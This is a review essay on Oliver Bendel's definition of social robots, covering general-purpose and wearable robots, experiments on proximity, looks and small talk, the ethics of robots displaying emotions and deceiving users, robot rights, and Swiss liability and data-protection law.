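Schulze, Kauffeld and Tanner (2022) build on the study's definition in *Soziale Roboter auf dem Weg in die Praxis*. Following a review by Henschel and colleagues, they report that there is no consensus on what makes social robots social. Developers think of functions such as recognising speech and emotions, while users think of a relationship and compare the robot to a friend. Schulze and colleagues propose that social robots use artificial intelligence to recognise people's messages and emotions, and communicate through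 both speech and gestures. Taken literally, this excludes Paro, which can't speak, and that seems unfortunate for a definition meant to bring the different traditions together.

### Is a social robot always a specialist?

In 2021, Bendel wrote that a social robot is never a generalist and always a specialist, but in the same chapter he says that NAO and Pepper can be used fairly universally and that Lio is versatile. Baraka and colleagues point out that NAO has played football, taught children and assisted people with cognitive impairments. They compare such robots to smartphones, which nobody would now call electronic phones, because new software keeps giving them new purposes. Saying that a robot specialises in each job through its program does not rescue Bendel's claim, because the program would then be the specialist and the machine would still be a generalist.

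Bendel has since moved far from the claim. His paper "The Universal Robot of the 21st Century", presented in Aarhus in August 2024 and published in February 2025, predicts a universal robot for the mass market in the foreseeable future. According to *Abstracts*, large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, play a central role in how such a robot would communicate, perceive and control its movements. He expects it to be perhaps one of the most powerful human tools in physical space and to bring individual, social and ecological problems. His March 2025 encyclopedia entry on robots for people with disabilities, quoted in *About Inclusive Robotics*, predicts that four-legged robots and two-legged general-purpose robots will become universal robots, "true generalists". A machine that helps a disabled person at home, talks to them and has a human shape would cover all five dimensions,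 making it both a social robot and a generalist.

The predecessors already exist. An older entry on the page *Launch of Figure 03* says that general-purpose robots don't truly exist and that the Unitree H1 doesn't deserve the label its maker sells it under. *The Rise of General-purpose Robots* calls them widespread and names Digit, Apollo and Figure 03. According to *The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games*, more than 2,000 humanoid robots from over 660 teams competed in Beijing in August 2026. The games included 30 sports and 21 competitions based on work in places such as factories, shops, households and offices. People steered the kickboxing robots by remote control. The tennis robots played autonomously at a modest level, and the fast runners had trouble stopping.

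Dropping the specialist claim would not damage the definition, because none of the five dimensions depends on it. General-purpose robots raise a separate problem with representation. According to the same page, BMW plans to have Figure 03 sort vehicle components at its plant in Spartanburg, in the United States. The robot has a human shape and a soft exterior meant to make work near people safer, so it has representation, proximity and benefit, and some interaction with the workers, but sorting parts requires hardly any communication. If two eyes on a display can make Relay a social robot, Figure 03 has an even stronger claim, although its job there is logistics. A general-purpose robot may have arms and legs simply because it has to use tools and stairs designed for people. As such robots become more common, a human shape becomes weaker evidence that a machine is social. That is awkward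 for Bendel, who suspects that representation may be the most important dimension.

### Robots on the body and robots among animals

Bendel has kept the five dimensions unchanged while applying them to new machines. In his September 2025 article *That Robot Suits You Well!*, he repeats them and introduces *wearable social robots*, which people carry on a necklace or attach to their clothes. He classifies these either as special wearable robots or as special social robots. *Initial Thoughts on Wearable Social Robots* gives the example of AIBI, a small robot that he wore around his neck during a conference talk in Naples. Such robots can offer games, information and navigation, describe the surroundings, or help with loneliness and anxiety. Bendel sees school pupils, prison inmates and disabled people as possible users, and he and Tamara Siegmann have examined what AIBI could do for astronauts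 on the way to Mars. The market is still small, and user forums for AIBI are full of questions and complaints.

AIBI easily fits most of the dimensions, and it gets as close to its user as a robot can without being an implant. Bendel also says that wearable social robots become part of the person, extending the person's senses and means of expression, but interaction and proximity both need two parties. If a robot describes the street to a blind wearer, the definition fits it better when the wearer talks to it as a companion than when they just listen, using it more like a pair of glasses.

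His 2025 chapter on robots and animals covers machines built for animals and machines that meet them by accident. The animals may be pets, livestock or wild, and according to *Abstracts* their reactions range from interest to lethargy and panic. Bendel wants researchers to work with engineers so that these encounters cause less suffering. He also compares the robots' purposes and their relationships to the animals. The short definition helps here because it depends on what a machine was made for. A delivery robot that frightens a dog has interacted with it at close range, but it wasn't made to interact with dogs.

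## What do the technical, ethical and legal parts contribute?

The definition takes up only the first 18 pages of *Soziale Roboter*. The rest of the book covers technical, ethical and other questions, but it has no chapter on law. The TA-SWISS study from the same year has one, as well as chapters by Bendel and Kreis on emotion and on ethics, and all of them are free to read.

### Faces, voices and hugs

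Chapter 2, by Andreas Bischof, is about how roboticists put social life into a form that machines can handle. People recognise a friendly greeting without analysing it, but an engineer who wants a robot to give one has to specify movements, sounds and lights. Several chapters cover parts of this task. Peter Remmers writes about the robot's shape, Kerstin Fischer about its voice, and Kathrin Janowski and Elisabeth André about its nonverbal behaviour. Felix Lindner's chapter on AI is probably the most dated, because it appeared before large language models were widely used.

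Bendel and Kreis describe how these elements work together when a robot displays an emotion. The robot can use visual signals such as wide eyes or coloured lights, sounds such as laughter or a stern voice, and touch, pressure or movement. Combining them comes closest to how people express feelings, because people usually use the whole body. To show fear, for example, a robot can open its eyes wide and scream.

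A robot's mouth movements easily go wrong. Robots such as Sophia and Harmony have carefully modelled faces, so people expect them to move equally well. Their motors are too coarse for that, and the smile fails or the lips don't match the words, which frightens people. Voices are easier to control. Developers can adjust them with SSML, a markup language similar to HTML. Its "Good News" command makes a voice sound euphoric, and developers also used SSML to make Alexa whisper. Even a plain machine noise can have an emotional effect. Cozmo beeps like a construction vehicle when it reverses, and people react because they have stopped thinking of it as a vehicle.

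For their chapter on robot hugs, Stocker, Korucu and Bendel used an online survey, so participants answered questions about hugs without receiving one. In *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht*, the ethics chapter of the TA-SWISS study, Bendel and Kreis mention the hugging robots HuggieBot and Hugvie and a planned one called HUGGIE. They see comfort as the main benefit, along with physical closeness during a pandemic, and deception as the main risk.

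### Three experiments on distance, looks and small talk

Bendel has since co-written three experiments with Katharina Kühne and others, which *Abstracts* summarises. They bear on proximity, representation and communication.

In the first, published in 2025, 66 participants saw people standing face to face with a robot at various distances. They pressed a button when they saw a woman in some blocks, and when they saw a man in others. The researchers assumed that people react faster to unpleasant things, so they took slower responses as a sign of comfort. Responses were slower when the person and the robot stood further apart, and the researchers conclude that people prefer more distance. How closely distance was linked to arousal depended on how human-like the robot was. Participants liked the most human-like robot less, and it aroused them more.

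Reaction time is a very indirect measure of comfort, since two figures standing far apart may take longer to look at. The participants also watched someone else stand near a robot rather than having one approach them. The result is a reasonable hint for designers deciding where a robot should stop, but they can't use it to set an exact distance.

In the second experiment, which was run online and also published in 2025, participants first read a short text about either robots as social companions or a neutral topic. They then rated pictures of robots for human-likeness, likability, trust and creepiness. The more human-like a robot seemed, the less they liked and trusted it and the creepier they found it. Reading about robots as companions raised liking and trust overall but did not weaken this pattern.

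Kühne and colleagues present this as an uncanny valley effect, but that hypothesis predicts that liking first rises with human-likeness and drops only shortly before full resemblance. They found a linear decline instead. Pictures also leave out movement and voice, which could make a robot either more charming or more disturbing. Still, both experiments count against the idea that a social robot improves as it copies people more closely, even if Bendel is right that representation matters more than the other dimensions.

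The third experiment, presented at a conference in Naples in September 2025, tested communication. To cause stress, the researchers first gave the 98 participants the Stroop task, which typically asks people to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. One group then had scripted small talk online with a simulated NAO, a second listened to the same NAO tell a neutral story, and a third did neither.

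Both the small talk and the story reduced stress. Small talk tended to work better, and it also maintained positive feelings and reduced negative ones. It helped people who were very stressed after the task more than people with chronic stress. According to the researchers' analysis, changes in positive feelings partly or fully accounted for the reduction in stress.

The comparison with the story matters most because it separates the effect of conversation from that of merely hearing a robot talk. The researchers report only a tendency for this comparison, and with 98 people in three groups, each group probably had only about 33. No group chatted with a person or a text-only chatbot, so the experiment can't show that the robot's body made any difference. The NAO was on a screen, so the results are better evidence about software robots than about a machine in the same room.

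### Showing emotions without having them

Bendel's chapter 8 is on social robots and morality. He and Kreis cover the same subject in the TA-SWISS study, starting from the difference between having an emotion and showing one. They point out that a person can hide a feeling or put on a false smile. A robot can only show emotions, because having them requires consciousness and machines have none. Bendel and Kreis think this could change in several decades if engineers combine robots with living organisms, but even then the change would come from the biological parts.

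They state this premise more than they argue for it. That is acceptable for Pepper or Cozmo, but the collection also has a chapter by Klaus Mainzer on artificial consciousness. A reader who considers the question open will find little here to settle it.

Bendel and Kreis list nine purposes for emotional displays. Three mainly serve the user, by making them feel good, helping them learn or entertaining them. Most robots therefore show positive emotions, though people also laugh at a cute robot's tantrum. Three other purposes are meant to arouse feelings in the user, build a relationship or make the robot seem credible. The remaining three benefit whoever runs the robot, by getting people to help it, forgive its mistakes or buy something. Bendel and Kreis add that someone could misuse a robot to deceive citizens about politics.

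On credibility, they argue that emotions make a robot seem lifelike and therefore trustworthy. This seems to conflict with the later picture experiment, in which people trusted the more human-like robots less. The two could both be true if friendly behaviour builds trust and a nearly human face reduces it, but none of the experiments described here tested this.

Social robots could use tactics that companies have already used to sell affection. Bendel and Kreis recall that in the 2000s a company called Artificial Life offered a virtual girlfriend for mobile phones, and users paid real money for virtual presents. Gatebox, a device with a hologram of a girl, sends its owner messages while he is out, saying that she misses him. But Bendel and Kreis don't think that every such product creates an artificial demand. They argue that care and therapy robots mostly come from small start-ups trying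 to meet a real need, though their solutions aren't always convincing.

### When is it deception?

Most of the manufacturers, developers and operators whom Bendel and Kreis surveyed wanted social robots to show emotions and empathy, and most did not see this as deception. They mainly argued that a robot working in a school or care home has to behave somewhat like the person who normally does the job. Bendel and Kreis note that the respondents may also have been protecting themselves, since they make their living from such robots.

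Some critics regard a human shape as deceptive in itself. Bendel and Kreis reply that shop-window mannequins would then be deceptive too. They suggest that deception begins when someone deliberately uses the robot's features to make people overlook something or misunderstand it. Even then, the pretence may be part of a game that both sides accept. For instance, some robots give an age that matches their looks, while others give the date they came onto the market.

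The mannequin is a good answer to the claim about shape, but it doesn't help with robots that say they are sad, because a mannequin makes no claims. Bendel and Kreis treat this separately as lying, which, unlike deception, requires language. A common dictionary definition of lying also requires awareness and intent. A robot has no awareness, but a programmer can give it goals, and it can say things that are untrue. Whether this is called lying matters less than who wanted the robot to say something false and why. Bendel and Kreis write that if the robot is only a means to an end, the ordinary ethics of deception applies directly. On that view, a company whose hologram claims to miss a customer is as responsible for the claim as if the company had written it on a card.

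Bendel's remedy borrows from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who interrupted the illusion on stage so that the audience would think about what it was watching. A robot can do the same by changing its appearance, making a mechanical noise or saying "I am only a machine". Bendel and Kreis concede that the effect may wear off and that it can disturb the relationship with the user. They also suggest a longer version, "I am only a machine, but …", because a conversation can go through a cloud service, staff may read it later, and in an extreme case the police could come to the user's door.

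The longer version is more useful because most adults know that Pepper is a machine, but they may well not know who is listening. For other users, no announcement will be enough. Children, very old people and people with mental impairments may not understand what a robot is, and Bendel and Kreis call these groups vulnerable. In their table of scenarios, they therefore address the risk that Paro deceives people with dementia by proposing an advance directive, in which people decide beforehand whether they want care robots. For a hugging robot, they again recommend making clear that it is only a machine, though hearing this during a hug might well reduce the comfort it is meant to give.

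### Human dignity and human contact

Some critics argue that social robots violate human dignity by isolating people, especially old or disabled people. Bendel and Kreis answer that this would be true only if people had nothing but robots. A robot can also give the residents of a care home something to talk about.

This reply is partly right, but it depends on what the care home does with the time it saves. Bendel and Kreis themselves write that operators can use social robots to cut staff. A resident who has one robot and fewer nurses has lost human contact, even if the robot isn't the only company left. The more important part of their answer therefore comes later in the chapter, where they insist that everyone has a basic right to enough contact with other people at every stage of life and should be free to choose who or what looks after them. They say plainly that robots can't replace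 the social side of human life, which is more cautious than Bendel's remark in the collection that robots can replace the social as well as copy it.

Bendel and Kreis also consider workers' dignity. A job that a robot can do may have been repetitive, and they ask whether it was good for anyone's dignity in the first place and whether the people who did it will find other work.

In chapter 5, Armin Grunwald examines social robots through technology assessment, the study of a technology's consequences in order to advise politicians and the public. In chapter 7, Johanna Seibt discusses integrative social robotics, which brings the humanities and social sciences into a robot's development from the beginning. Both approaches fit the view that ethics should shape robots before they reach a care home.

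Bendel and Kreis put more weight on the freedom of research. They see machine ethics mainly as a way to gain knowledge, so they think researchers may build immoral machines as well as moral ones. Whether such a machine should leave the laboratory is a separate decision, to be made case by case. They warn against intervening too early in the development of social robots and suspect companies of using ethical guidelines to avoid laws. But they list bans in certain places and a limit on the number of robots in an area as possible measures. Their caution about intervening makes sense for prototypes, but it is hard to see how intervention could come too early for products already in use with children or dementia patients.

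### Can a robot have rights?

Bendel and Kreis tie moral rights to consciousness or the ability to feel or suffer. People have such rights, animals can have them, and robots can't. As far as the robot itself is concerned, people may treat it however they like.

Mistreating a robot can still do harm. A robot belongs to someone, and some experts fear that people who abuse a human-like or animal-like machine will become more brutal towards real people and animals. The difficult case for Bendel and Kreis is a sex robot that says no and whose user carries on. The refusal is only simulated, so the user doesn't wrong the robot. But the behaviour can be reprehensible, because the user ignores a refusal and practises something that may carry over to people. Whether it does is an empirical question, and for violence against sex robots their table lists both possibilities.

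The final chapter of the collection, by Ayanda Rogge and Teresa Lindenauer, has the English title "Androids shouldn't be Slaves", a reversal of Joanna Bryson's 2010 essay title "Robots Should Be Slaves". The chapter may conflict with Bendel's view that robots have no rights less than its title suggests. That view implies that slavery can't wrong a robot, but someone who shares it can still object to android slaves because of what owning them might do to the owners.

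An entity doesn't need feelings to have legal rights. Companies, for example, own property, sign contracts and pay damages. A legislature could therefore give robots some kind of legal personality even if Bendel is right about their moral status. The collection comes closest to this subject in its chapters on morality and on androids, but lawyers discuss it in detail in the TA-SWISS study.

### What the law says

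In *Rechtliche Aspekte sozialer Roboter*, Monika Simmler and Olivia Zingg of the University of St. Gallen explain how Swiss law applies to social robots. The text condenses their 117-page legal opinion of the same title (Simmler and Zingg, 2021). This shorter version is chapter 9 of the full study, *Soziale Roboter, Empathie und Emotionen* (Schulze, Bendel and colleagues, 2021), on pages 130 to 148. The study's suggested citation gives pages 135 to 153, apparently by mistake.

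According to Simmler and Zingg, no country has a complete code of robot law, so courts have to apply existing rules. Under these, a robot is a thing and can't owe damages or commit a crime. Criminal guilt requires someone who could have acted differently, whereas people see a robot's failure as an accident or a technical fault. Lawyers have discussed an "e-person", a robot with limited legal personality and its own funds for paying damages. Simmler and Zingg consider this possible in civil law but comparatively radical. In criminal law, it would be much harder to treat a robot as guilty or as a victim, and they point out that even animals count as things there.

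Responsibility therefore falls on people and companies. Simmler and Zingg distinguish four roles.

| Role | When they may have to pay damages | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | if the robot was defective, even without fault; or if the firm can't show that it took due care | no direct duties, but has to design robots that others can use lawfully |
| Distributor | for supplying a faulty robot, failing to warn about risks, or other negligence | no specific duties |
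| Implementer, such as a care home | for breach of contract or negligence, for example poor maintenance or supervision | main responsibility |
| User, such as a resident | for breach of contract or negligence, but not after proper use with the necessary precautions | usually the protected person, but responsible when collecting other people's data |

One of their examples is a care robot that hugs a patient too tightly and causes an injury. The patient can claim against the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, but has to prove that the robot was defective. Proving a defect is hard when many firms supplied the parts and the software. It is harder still if the robot learns, because it may have picked up the dangerous behaviour after the sale. Some lawyers would then hold the person who trained it responsible. A criminal conviction for negligence would require proof that a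 particular person breached a duty of care and could have foreseen and avoided the injury. Criminal law doesn't allow strict liability, since nobody may be punished without guilt.

Much therefore depends on how much care the law expects. Simmler and Zingg name three factors that raise the standard: how many tasks the robot takes over, how freely it acts, and how social it is. The first two reduce people's control while the robot is running, which moves responsibility back to those who designed it and decided to use it. To estimate how social a robot is, they turn Bendel's five dimensions into questions. Is the robot meant for direct, empathetic interaction with people? Does it use speech, gestures and facial expressions to arouse emotions? Does it enter someone's personal sphere? Does it imitate a living being as closely as possible? What does it help with, and how much?

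This is probably the best practical use of the dimensions, and it avoids the trouble with Bendel's decision rule, because a lawyer can ask how social a robot is without drawing a line between social and not social. The first four questions work well, since a robot that comes close, looks alive and plays on people's feelings can do harm that a conveyor belt can't. The question about benefit is less clear, because Simmler and Zingg don't explain why a more helpful robot should require more care. A great benefit might equally justify a greater risk. The questions also largely leave out animals, as four of the five are about people.

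Simmler and Zingg consider data protection the best-prepared area of law. A social robot nearly always processes personal data, and in care this often includes health data, which the law protects more strictly. The operator may use the data only for the stated purpose, must make it apparent that data is being collected, and must collect no more than necessary. The last requirement conflicts with the use of learning robots, which improve as they collect more data. One option is a camera that records only movements or automatically anonymises faces. The chapter also describes a revision of the Swiss data protection act, in force since September 2023, which requires privacy-friendly design and default settings. Simmler and Zingg expect that operators of most social robots will have to assess the risks before they start. Bendel and Kreis found that practice lagged behind even the older rules,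 as robots in shopping centres and airports rarely tell visitors anything about data protection.

Liability is less settled. Simmler and Zingg think current law works as long as one can trace the damage to somebody's action, and they expect gaps where a robot's behaviour was unforeseeable. Making operators liable without fault would close some of these gaps, but they doubt that social robots are dangerous enough to justify it and fear that it would discourage innovation. For now, they advise everyone involved to take all possible precautions, including making later updates possible, and to document them, because after an accident it is easy to claim that the danger was obvious.
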